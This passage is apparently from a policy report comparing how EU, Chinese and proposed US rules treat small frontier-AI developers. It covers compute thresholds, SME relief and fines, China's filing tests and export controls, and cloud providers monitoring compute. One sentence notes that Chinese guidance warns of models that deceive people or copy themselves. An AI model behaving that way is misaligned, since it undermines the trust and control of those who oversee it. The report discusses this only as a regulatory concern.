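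Later reinforcement learning would add to this figure, and synthetic data might too. *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), Mistral AI's training summary for one of its small models, says the company used its own models to generate some of the data. If Mistral did the same for Large 3 and kept the data private, it would also have to count the compute used to generate that data.

Large 3 could therefore be on either side of the threshold. Mistral's label would be correct if the total is below 10^25 or if the Commission has accepted an argument that the model poses no systemic risk. Mistral may also use the label for both classes, since every model with systemic risk is also a general-purpose model.

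The Decoder reports that Mistral released Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model. So if Large 3 is below the threshold, Mistral would probably need only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. If it is above the threshold, Mistral must notify the Commission, write the documentation and meet all four systemic-risk duties. Mistral might have a reasonable case for an exemption, because its aim, according to The Decoder, is to match other leading open models, not the best models of any kind.

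The deadline for Mistral Medium 3.5 depends on whether it comes from the same main training run as version 3.0, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one such run as a single model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0* page gives 7 May 2025 as the base model's release date and lists version 3.5, from April 2026, in the same family, but a shared family name doesn't establish a shared training run. If the two versions come from the same run, the deadline for 3.5 is August 2027, but if Mistral trained it afresh, the duties applied from its release.

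Inflection is a simpler example because it officially reported that Inflection-2 was above the threshold. If it still offers that model in the EU, it has until August 2027 to comply, regardless of how few staff remain. Developers A, B and C from the earlier comparison would all have systemic-risk duties if they released their models in the EU today, because 2 × 10^26 operations is 20 times the threshold. Developer A would have these duties even without any revenue.

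### Pressure to raise the threshold

The threshold is still 10^25 in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without going through the full legislative process. Article 51 requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have improved.

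France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, also supported revising it. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six studies on classifying models, including work on compute and on a model's reach. The internal note from February 2026 listed reviewing the compute threshold as a priority for that year. But by April the Commission had not committed to a change, and tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

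That is more than the Code's drafters had planned for. They wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and that they doubted 10^25 would remain the right threshold.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would match the American laws and almost certainly exempt Large 3 from the automatic duties, if they cover it now. It would also remove those duties from any other model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, including capable ones built with efficient methods. The Commission could still designate those models, but it would have to identify each one and justify the designation. At present, the developer has to notify the Commission and prove that its model doesn't belong in the class.

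## What relief does the EU give small providers, and does it reach frontier startups?

The EU's AI Act gives smaller companies simpler paperwork, reduced fees and lower maximum fines. Nearly all of this relief is for companies that make "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A frontier lab can count as a small company even if it has billions of euros, but that status does little to reduce its duties for its model.

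### Who counts as small

The Act's limits for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) come from the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003). The limits for small mid-caps, the next size up, come from the Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025).

| Class | Staff | Yearly turnover | Balance sheet total |
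|---|---|---|---|
| SME | Under 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Under 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

A company must meet the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits. The balance sheet total is the value of everything the company owns, including cash.

An independent laboratory with 60 staff, no turnover and €2 billion in cash would qualify as an SME, even though its balance sheet is more than 46 times the SME limit. The European Commission lets companies exceed either the turnover or the balance-sheet limit if they meet the other, because it thought a turnover limit alone would be unfair to retailers and distributors, whose sales are naturally high. The same rule also helps laboratories that have a lot of money but no sales.

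The effect resembles that of the "and" in the FRONTIER Act, but the EU also counts staff. Even with no sales, the laboratory would become a small mid-cap if it grew to 400 people and a large company at 750. In California, it would stay in the lower tier at any headcount.

A company changes class only after it has been over or under a limit for two accounting periods in a row. If the laboratory passes 250 staff in 2027 and stays above that in 2028, it remains an SME until it closes its 2028 accounts. A new company without approved accounts uses a good-faith estimate.

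EU lawmakers added small mid-caps to the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They wanted to ease the transition for companies that outgrow the SME class and suddenly face the rules for large companies.

Negotiators agreed in June 2026 on a wider definition of small mid-caps for some other EU laws, including two on financial markets. It would cover companies with fewer than 1,000 staff and either up to €200 million in turnover or up to €172 million in assets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). The AI Act refers to the Commission's 2025 recommendation, so the wider limits wouldn't automatically apply to it.

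### Owners and investors

A company may have to add its owners' figures to its own. If another company holds at least 25% of its capital or votes but doesn't control it, that owner is normally a "partner", and the company adds the same percentage of the partner's staff, turnover and balance sheet. An owner with a majority of the votes, or the right to appoint most of the board, is "linked", and the company adds all of that owner's figures.

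Suppose an industrial company with 1,000 staff, €400 million in turnover and a larger balance sheet buys into the 60-person laboratory:

| Stake | Staff counted | Turnover counted | Laboratory's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | None | SME |
| 30% | 360 | €120 million | Small mid-cap |
| 60% | 1,060 | €400 million | Large company |

The US state laws would ignore the 30% stake unless it gave the investor control. Under the EU definitions, the laboratory would no longer qualify for either class if a technology company with 100,000 staff bought a quarter of it.

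Venture capital companies, universities and institutional investors can hold 25% or more of a company without counting as its partners, as long as they don't control it, alone or jointly. A laboratory that raised its €2 billion from several venture funds can therefore still be an SME.

The small mid-cap definition is looser. An investment fund can own a majority of a company without the two being treated as linked if they keep separate accounts and the fund has a plan to sell its stake. A 60-person laboratory owned by such a fund might fail the SME test because the fund's other companies are counted with it, yet still qualify as a small mid-cap.

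The AI Act's new definitions cite only the passages setting the size limits, not those on owners and investors. A laboratory might therefore argue that its owners' figures don't count. That argument would probably fail, because the limits depend on the counting rules that follow them, and the EU's explanatory text refers to the definitions in each annex as a whole.

### What the relief covers

| Relief | Who can use it | What it covers |
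|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs and small mid-caps | High-risk systems |
| Quality management in proportion to size | All providers, but especially SMEs and small mid-caps | High-risk systems |
| Simplified version of parts of the quality system | SMEs without partner or linked companies | High-risk systems |
| Reduced fees for conformity assessment, the check before a system goes on sale | SMEs | High-risk systems |
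| Priority access to regulatory sandboxes | SMEs, and small mid-caps in a possible EU-level sandbox | AI systems |
| Lower maximum fines | SMEs and, for most breaches, small mid-caps | Mainly AI systems |
| Simplified ways of following the Code of Practice | SMEs and small mid-caps | General-purpose models |

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product built on one or more models. A startup that builds a hiring tool on another company's model provides a high-risk system and can use most of this relief. A laboratory that only supplies a general-purpose model can't, because its duties come from a different chapter of the Act.

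The Omnibus extended the relief for high-risk systems. The Commission must produce a simplified documentation form, which outside assessors must accept. Before the amendments, only microenterprises (fewer than ten staff) could use the simplified quality system, but now any SME without partner or linked companies can. A small provider must still apply the rigour needed to make its system comply, so the lighter procedures don't lower the safety standard.

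Lawmakers also postponed the high-risk rules for companies of every size. The rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The extra 12 or 16 months may well help a small company with a high-risk product more than the simplified form does.

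The European Union's amendments do not change Articles 51 to 55, which classify general-purpose models and set out their providers' duties. None of the new simplified procedures applies to a model's technical documentation, and the four systemic-risk duties have no separate version for small companies.

Sandboxes come closest to helping a frontier startup directly. A sandbox is a supervised environment in which a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time before selling it. Each member state must have access to at least one by 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may also set up an EU-level sandbox for systems it supervises, including most products a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

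The 60-person laboratory could use this sandbox to test a chatbot and get advice from the regulator that also oversees its model. But the sandbox covers only the chatbot, so the laboratory would still need a full safety programme for the underlying model if that model has systemic risk.

### Small companies and the Code of Practice

A model provider's size matters mainly in the Code of Practice. The Act requires the Code's reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity. In the Safety and Security chapter, the drafters accept that SMEs and small mid-caps should be able to comply in simplified ways, such as through exemption from some reporting commitments. Small signatories can also ask the AI Office for support or resources.

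This relief is fairly weak because the chapter has no separate, shorter set of commitments for small companies. A startup would have to work out with the AI Office how much it could simplify. It could probably send shorter or less frequent reports, but it couldn't skip assessing whether its model helps with biological weapons, because the Act itself requires providers to assess systemic risks.

A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as many less well-known developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany; Mistral, Pleias and LINAGORA from France; and Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission doesn't give the companies' sizes, so the list doesn't show how many are SMEs.

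A small company's signature on the Code is not good evidence that it can afford the safety commitments, because a company without systemic-risk models can sign without having to carry out the safety chapter. For such a company, the useful parts are the copyright chapter and a standard form for documenting a model, which providers of any size can use. Companies can also sign individual chapters, as xAI did when it accepted only the safety chapter.

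### Fines for a system and fines for a model

The Act has separate fine rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. For most breaches involving a system, Article 99 limits the fine to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. The Omnibus extended the SME rule to small mid-caps.

Article 101, on general-purpose models, uses the same two figures, but the higher one applies to every provider. The Omnibus did not amend this article, so small model providers have no equivalent protection.

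For an SME with €20 million in turnover, the calculation is:

- **AI system:** 3% of €20 million is €600,000, which is lower than €15 million, so the maximum is €600,000.
- **General-purpose model:** €15 million is higher than €600,000, so the maximum is €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's turnover.

| Company | Maximum for a system | Maximum for a model |
|---|---|---|
| SME, no turnover | €0 | €15 million |
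| SME, €20 million turnover | €600,000 | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap, €140 million turnover | €4.2 million | €15 million |
| Large company, €1 billion turnover | €30 million | €30 million |

Both maximums can apply to the same startup. Suppose the company with €20 million in turnover sells a chatbot built on its own model. The maximum fine is €600,000 if it fails to mark the chatbot's images as AI-generated, and 25 times that if it fails to publish a summary of the model's training data. The Commission would decide both cases, because the AI Office is legally part of it under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

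These are maximums, and the Commission must set a proportionate fine. For breaches involving a model, it must also consider commitments the provider made under the Code, which gives a small company another reason to sign. But Article 101, unlike Article 99, does not require regulators to consider the economic viability of smaller companies.

The first row of the table shows a flaw in the lower maximum. A laboratory with €2 billion in cash but no turnover in the previous year couldn't be fined for most breaches involving a system, because the maximum fine would be 3% of zero. The AI Office could still order it to fix or withdraw the system and charge it for enforcement costs. A revenue-based fine under Anthropic's proposal for Congress would have the same problem.

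The €15 million maximum in Article 101 is reasonable for this laboratory, at 0.75% of its cash. It is much harsher for a low-budget developer whose only model is far below the frontier. That developer faces the same maximum because Article 101 covers every general-purpose model, not only those with systemic risk. If lawmakers copied the SME rule into Article 101, they would protect the low-budget developer but also reduce the rich laboratory's maximum to zero. A test that also included cash or funding would distinguish between the two.

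### What European startups asked for

European startups have lobbied against the model rules at least twice. In 2023, while EU institutions were negotiating the Act, Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed binding rules for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then usually called. They argued that Europe should regulate risky uses of AI and that heavy obligations on models would hold back the few European companies challenging the American ones. That November, the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models.

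They got part of what they wanted. The deal negotiators reached in December kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, but reserved the strictest ones for models with systemic risk and exempted many open models from some of the paperwork. Startups with models below the threshold of 10^25 operations benefited considerably, but those above it got no relief based on their size.

In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of both the model rules and the high-risk rules. The Commission refused, and the duties for new models began on schedule that August. The Omnibus later delayed only the high-risk rules, from which small companies with AI applications had also asked for relief. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) reports that the trade group's members considered the high-risk duties disproportionate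 for small companies, and that the amendments help with several of their concerns.

In 2023, civil-society groups and AI researchers opposed the move towards self-regulation, partly because it would shift the burden from a few model developers to the many companies that build on their models. Those companies are often small, and they can't inspect how someone else trained a model or fix a fault in it. In 2025, civil-society groups also opposed a pause, arguing that it would leave people without protection and put companies that had already prepared at a disadvantage.

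The point about shifting the burden is the strongest reply to the startups because it also concerns small companies. A startup that builds a hiring tool needs information from the developer of the underlying model to show that the tool complies. The European Union's amended text requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the developer will provide, and now allows fines if they don't. Developers of free and open-source tools, but not of general-purpose models, are exempt from this duty.

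This argument supports basic documentation duties for any model that other companies use. It gives less support to the systemic-risk duties, which are mainly meant to protect the public. The startups have a stronger argument about what those duties cost a company with little money, but the laboratory with €2 billion would qualify for the same SME relief even though it can afford them.

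## What must a Chinese AI startup do before it can release a model?

A Chinese startup that wants to open its own chatbot to the public in mainland China must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. This requirement applies regardless of training compute, revenue or headcount, so a company with ten staff goes through the same procedure as Baidu. Most of the required tests concern the model's answers on politics and other sensitive subjects, and they barely cover the catastrophic risks that the American laws address.

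### Who has to file

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. This includes offering a model through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use it. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

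Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The measures don't define this phrase, but a chatbot that anyone can ask about the news would almost certainly qualify.

Suppose developers A and D from the earlier comparison were Chinese. If A used its model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, only for its own research, it would have nothing to file. D would have to file its much smaller model before opening a chatbot to the public. The American state laws, by contrast, cover A but not D.

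Companies can face three procedures with similar names:

| Procedure | Who goes through it | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation or content-generating algorithms that could influence public opinion | CAC |
| Generative AI filing | A company that opens a service on its own model | The provincial internet regulator, then CAC |
| Registration | A company whose service calls a model that someone has already filed | The provincial internet regulator |

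Algorithm filing is older than the Interim Measures. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI regulation, dates it to the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which rules on synthetic content extended in January 2023. The 2023 extension also covers companies that only supply the technology behind someone else's service. Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions only this older filing. Regulators developed the separate filing for generative models out of the security assessment as they put the measures into practice. A startup with its own chatbot usually needs both filings.

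Registration requires much less than a full filing because the developer of the underlying model has already passed the tests. A startup that builds a tutoring app on DeepSeek's API would normally register the app with its province and tell users which filed model it uses. If the startup instead downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it and ran its own version, it would probably need a full filing. The EU's working test would exempt most startups that do this.

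### From application to filing number

A filing normally goes through five steps:

1. The startup tests its training data and its model, and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial internet regulator with an application form, its user agreement, its instructions for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents, try out the model and ask for corrections.
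4. They pass the application to CAC, which reviews it again.
5. If CAC accepts the filing, it issues a number, and the startup can open the service.

The tests come from a technical document of February 2024 known as TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A national standard with the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but an applicant has little reason to ignore the criteria that officials use. These are the main figures in the 2024 document:

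| What the provider prepares or tests | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, checked by hand | 96% acceptable |
| List of blocked keywords | 10,000 entries |
| Bank of test questions | 2,000 questions covering 31 risks |
| Answers to 1,000 questions from the bank | 90% acceptable |
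| 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| 300 questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

The last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses anything political. The provider needs a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. In a test of 300 of them, the model may refuse no more than 15. In a test of 300 questions from the bank it should refuse, it must refuse at least 285. A crude keyword filter would have trouble passing both tests, because the same words can appear in a forbidden question and a permitted one.

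The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as content that incites subversion or separatism, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations such as unfair competition, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate answers in services that need high reliability. The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for the others.

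The hand-checking would take one person a little under five weeks, assuming two minutes per item. The table lists 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 tests of refusal, and checking all 5,600 would take about 187 hours. The startup also has to write the question banks, remove bad training data and retrain the model if it fails, which together probably cost more than the checking. A large internet company may already have censors, keyword lists and contacts at the regulator from its other products, but a new laboratory has to build or buy them.

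### Waiting times and official counts

In February 2026, Beijing officials said that the average filing time in the city had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They credited one-to-one guidance for applicants. A startup in a province with few applications could wait longer, because Beijing has an unusual amount of experience with filings. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) puts the city's share at 30% of all the models filed in China. Difficult cases can also take longer than the average, since a model that fails a test may go through several rounds of corrections.

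A laboratory that spends $10 million a month will spend $20 million on salaries, chips and other expenses during a two-month wait, before the product earns anything in China. In the meantime, it can still improve the model, sell to customers abroad or use the model internally.

The official counts have grown quickly. The table combines figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026). Its first row is the totals minus the 2025 figures.

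| Period | New filings | Total filed | New registrations | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 302 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 | 955 |

New filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations rose faster, from about 28 a month to 52, and in September and October they reached 112 a month. A larger share of new services therefore relies on a model that someone else has filed.

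These figures are counts of services, and ABC Color warns against reading them as counts of companies or models, since one company can file several services. They also include only successful applications. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many applications CAC rejected or companies abandoned.

### How the startup laboratories fared

CAC approved chatbots from some startups at the same time as those from large companies. The first group of companies with approved chatbots, at the end of August 2023, included Baidu, ByteDance and three startups, Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan. The measures had been in force for about two weeks, and Baichuan was less than five months old. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, opened its chatbot to the public about two weeks after this first group. Moonshot, a startup founded that spring, opened its Kimi chatbot to everyone in November.

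In September 2026, CAC announced three more filings, all for AI services that run on phones, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). Two belong to the phone makers Honor and Xiaomi, and the third to StepFun, a startup founded in 2023.

Investors do not seem to regard the filing rules as a fatal problem either. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In July, Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Investors could read the company's account of its regulatory risks in its prospectus. But this evidence covers only companies that got through the filing process, since a startup that gave up during it would have left no prospectus.

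### Open weights and customers abroad

The Chinese central government's measures regulate services and don't mention open weights. A laboratory that only publishes a model's weights for download therefore doesn't appear to need a filing, although anyone who uses those weights to run a public service in China must file. Services for users abroad also fall outside the measures. This matters for companies such as MiniMax, which earned most of its revenue outside mainland China in the year before it listed.

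In a separate move, China's commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. The change would ban exports of six and require licences for the other 17. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November, but a temporary rule took effect immediately, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, stresses that registration isn't a licence and that it's also required for exports already under way.

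The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- at least 10^26 training operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten in overall performance, a specialised task, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure

The 10^26 figure matches the one in the American state laws. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no released Chinese model estimated to have reached it. The parameter test would apply sooner, because it counts every parameter in a mixture-of-experts model, not only the active ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of four Chinese models over the parameter limit.

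A low-budget developer such as D could meet the top-ten test, because a capable model trained with only 3 × 10^24 operations might rank among the ten most efficient to train. D would then need a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer. The draft would only control the transfer of D's technology abroad and would not make the model safer at home.

The rules for a startup therefore depend heavily on how it releases the model. The right-hand column applies only to models that meet one of the tests.

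| Form of release | Filing for a public service in China | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Own chatbot for the Chinese public | Full filing | None |
| App on another company's filed model | Registration | None |
| API or web access for users abroad | None | Outside the draft's controls |
| Open weights | Apparently none for publication alone | Register now; automatic licence under the draft |
| Model installed on a foreign customer's servers | None | Register now; licence under the draft |

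The Commerce Ministry explained the distinction in answers to reporters, published in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A foreign customer who uses an API receives the model's answers, but the technology stays in China. If the model runs abroad on the Chinese company's own cloud, the company could get an automatic licence. The ministry also plans to exempt technology that is already public, which gives laboratories a reason to publish new models before the rule becomes final.

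DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations by 23 October, a week after the announcement. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that the registrations covered open-source releases and licensing abroad, and that MiniMax had registered some models it had not yet released. Registration was quick for at least these two companies, but the licensing stage could be harder. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) predicts that the restrictions will hamper development because laboratories are training ever larger models. Alibaba has announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

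The export rules may also make it harder for founders to sell a startup. A Chinese developer of listed technology must now register if its owner or controller becomes foreign, and after the revision it would need a licence if the technology is restricted. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese authorities had already forced Meta to reverse its purchase of Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore. These rules would probably affect startups more than Alibaba, because a foreign takeover is a plausible way for a startup's investors to get their money back but a very unlikely one for Alibaba's.

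### What China requires on catastrophic risk

Unlike the EU's rules, the filing tests don't require anyone to assess whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. The 2024 document does tell providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it attaches no test questions or pass rate to this advice.

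New rules in 2025 mostly extended the existing approach. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes four that bear on safety:

- **Cybersecurity Law.** An amendment passed in October 2025 added an article on AI, which supports the technology's development and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and assessment. It sets no threshold for dangerous models.
- **Reports of cybersecurity incidents.** Most network operators must report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial regulator within four hours.
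- **Emergency guide for generative AI.** It asks providers to report serious incidents immediately if there are five within 24 hours, if they affect more than 10,000 users, or if they could have a harmful social effect. Its examples include grave breaches of core socialist values and large data leaks.
- **Draft ethics rules.** Researchers would need an expert review for some AI projects, including highly autonomous decision systems and systems that can guide public opinion.

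Unlike California's law, the incident rule could require a startup to report stolen model weights even when nobody is hurt, if officials consider the theft serious enough. Because the ethics draft covers research, it could apply even to a laboratory that never offers its model to the public and therefore never has to file it.

The changes in 2026 did not fill the gap either. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July, but they address the user's relationship with the product. October's draft export rules come closest to addressing catastrophic risk. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the Commerce Ministry justified them partly by the need to keep AI under human control. But a developer could comply by keeping the technology in China, whether or not it was safe. China still has no general AI law, although its planning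 agency called in July for faster work on one.

Chinese officials have considerable power over a dangerous model once they know about it. Under Article 19 of the measures, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Unlike the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, this power covers small models, but it applies only to public services, so regulators cannot use it against a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

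### Burden or shelter?

The regime probably burdens newcomers. Every company that opens its own model to the public needs the same keyword list and question banks, and a small company has fewer users over whom to spread the cost. The vague phrase in Article 17 and the officials' own tests give officials discretion, which favours companies that know the regulator well. The rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) objects that political requirements are becoming part of how companies design and run AI systems. A startup can't simply add the keyword filter at the end, because the rules also affect what data it trains on.

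A startup that skips the procedure risks enforcement. CAC targeted unfiled models, among other abuses, in a national campaign in 2025. By June of that year, platforms in Shanghai had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline for various violations, Mondaq reports. In 2026, the first stage of another campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree. Neither figure separates startups from larger companies, or missing filings from bad content.

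Newcomers may find the requirements more manageable than the list makes them look. The main tests have published pass marks, so a startup can run them before it applies. It can also start with registration and file its own model later, once it has customers. Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, all young companies, got through the process in 2023 at the same time as the giants, and the Beijing figure suggests that the wait has since become shorter.

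The rules also protect Chinese startups from some foreign competition. Article 20 of the measures lets officials block foreign services that don't comply, and the leading American laboratories don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. A Chinese newcomer therefore competes at home mainly with other companies that have to file. Beijing's individual help for applicants suggests that newcomers may also benefit from city governments that want successful AI companies.

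Chinese startups had a protected market of more than 700 million generative AI users by June 2026, so it is hard to credit their growth to light or predictable rules. The filing duty clearly did not keep well-funded laboratories out. There is much less evidence about low-budget developers with their own models, because the official counts don't give the size of the companies or record who gave up. Companies that only build an app have the easiest route, and the rise in registrations suggests that many can complete it.

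## Can cloud providers police small developers on the state's behalf?

China's regulator learns of a model when a company applies to offer it to the public, and the American and European rules mostly rely on developers to report themselves. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could alert the state earlier because they know which customers have rented enough chips to train a frontier model. No US law in force requires them to report this routinely. Federal attempts to change that have concerned foreign customers, while California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered American startups too.

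### Four jobs for a cloud provider

A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Such a cluster costs so much that a startup usually has to rent one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the companies that rent out the chips as intermediaries, much as governments use banks to detect money laundering. Few companies can host a frontier training run, and they can ignore customers who rent too few chips for one.

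| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the data centre, and the models and data in it | Adequate against opportunistic thieves, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Record-keeper | Keep records of who rented which chips and for how long | High, since providers already do this for billing |
| Verifier | Check the customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of compute | Likely for large training runs, but not for details such as the training data |
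| Enforcer | Limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules | High for a whole account, but not yet possible for a single model without seeing code or data |

Record-keeping by cloud providers would fill a gap in the state laws. Developer A, the laboratory with no revenue in the comparison of federal bills, would never have to publish a transparency report if it used its model only for research. But if A rented its chips, the provider's records would show that A had bought enough compute for a frontier model. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could often keep these records until an official makes a lawful request, and that regulators might require automatic reports only for very large training runs.

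Enforcement could hurt a startup much more than a large company. Google can train on its own chips, but a startup with one supplier may have to stop work if that supplier cuts it off. The paper recommends a process for appeals and corrective action.

### How quickly a cluster reaches 10^26

Executive Order 14110 told companies to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking. SB 1047 used almost the same definition. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the American compute threshold in under two weeks:

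10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs are slower. At 40% of peak speed, the same cluster would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table assumes that every run operates at 40% of peak speed and that each chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second.

| Chips | Peak speed of the cluster | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
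| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 16,384 (as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1) | 1.6 × 10^19 | 18 days | 177 days |
| 2,048 (as many as DeepSeek used for V3) | 2 × 10^18 | 141 days | 3.9 years |

The second and third clusters could each train a 10^26 model within six months, yet both are below the size at which a company would have had to report them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold misses some capable clusters. Their example of a 10^26 run uses about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That cluster would peak at about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, so a company would not have had to report it either. The example also seems to overstate the number of chips, since roughly 38,000 would be enough at an H100's usual peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second.

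A rule meant to find developers should therefore count how much each customer rents over time, whatever the size of the cluster.

### What the provider can and can't see

Billing records give an upper limit on a customer's compute. A startup that rents 20,000 of these chips for 120 days can perform at most 2.1 × 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak speed, it would perform 8.3 × 10^25, which is under the threshold. A provider can't tell from the bill alone which figure is closer to the actual total, or whether the startup trained one large model or ten small ones.

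Providers can narrow down which customers are doing large training runs with measurements that many already collect to keep their equipment running, such as power use, chip activity and traffic between machines. A large training run keeps its chips steadily busy, the machines exchange data in regular patterns, and little data goes in or out over the internet.

Software can recognize some of these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre.

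Even a 5% error rate in identifying frontier training runs could be too high. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and its software misjudges 5% of each kind. The software would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs, along with about 50 other jobs. Before reporting anyone, the provider would need to ask customers what they were doing, and a startup might have to answer those questions in the middle of a training run.

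Customers could also disguise their work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers classification ready for use with cooperative customers but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against evasion. Disguising a run usually makes it less efficient, which is some deterrent when the chips cost tens of millions of dollars.

A provider normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, so it can't tell whether the developer trained a model on biological sequences, whether the developer tested it for dangerous capabilities, or what the tests found. Confidential computing might eventually help by having a protected part of the chip certify one fact about a run, such as which safety test the developer used, without revealing anything else. Developers and providers have yet to prove that this works for frontier training.

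Cloud monitoring also does little to detect low-budget developers. Developer D's run of 3 × 10^24 operations would take 2,048 chips about six weeks, and a provider looking for runs of 10^26 operations would have no reason to examine it. Lowering the threshold enough to include D would subject many more customers to monitoring, most of them harmless.
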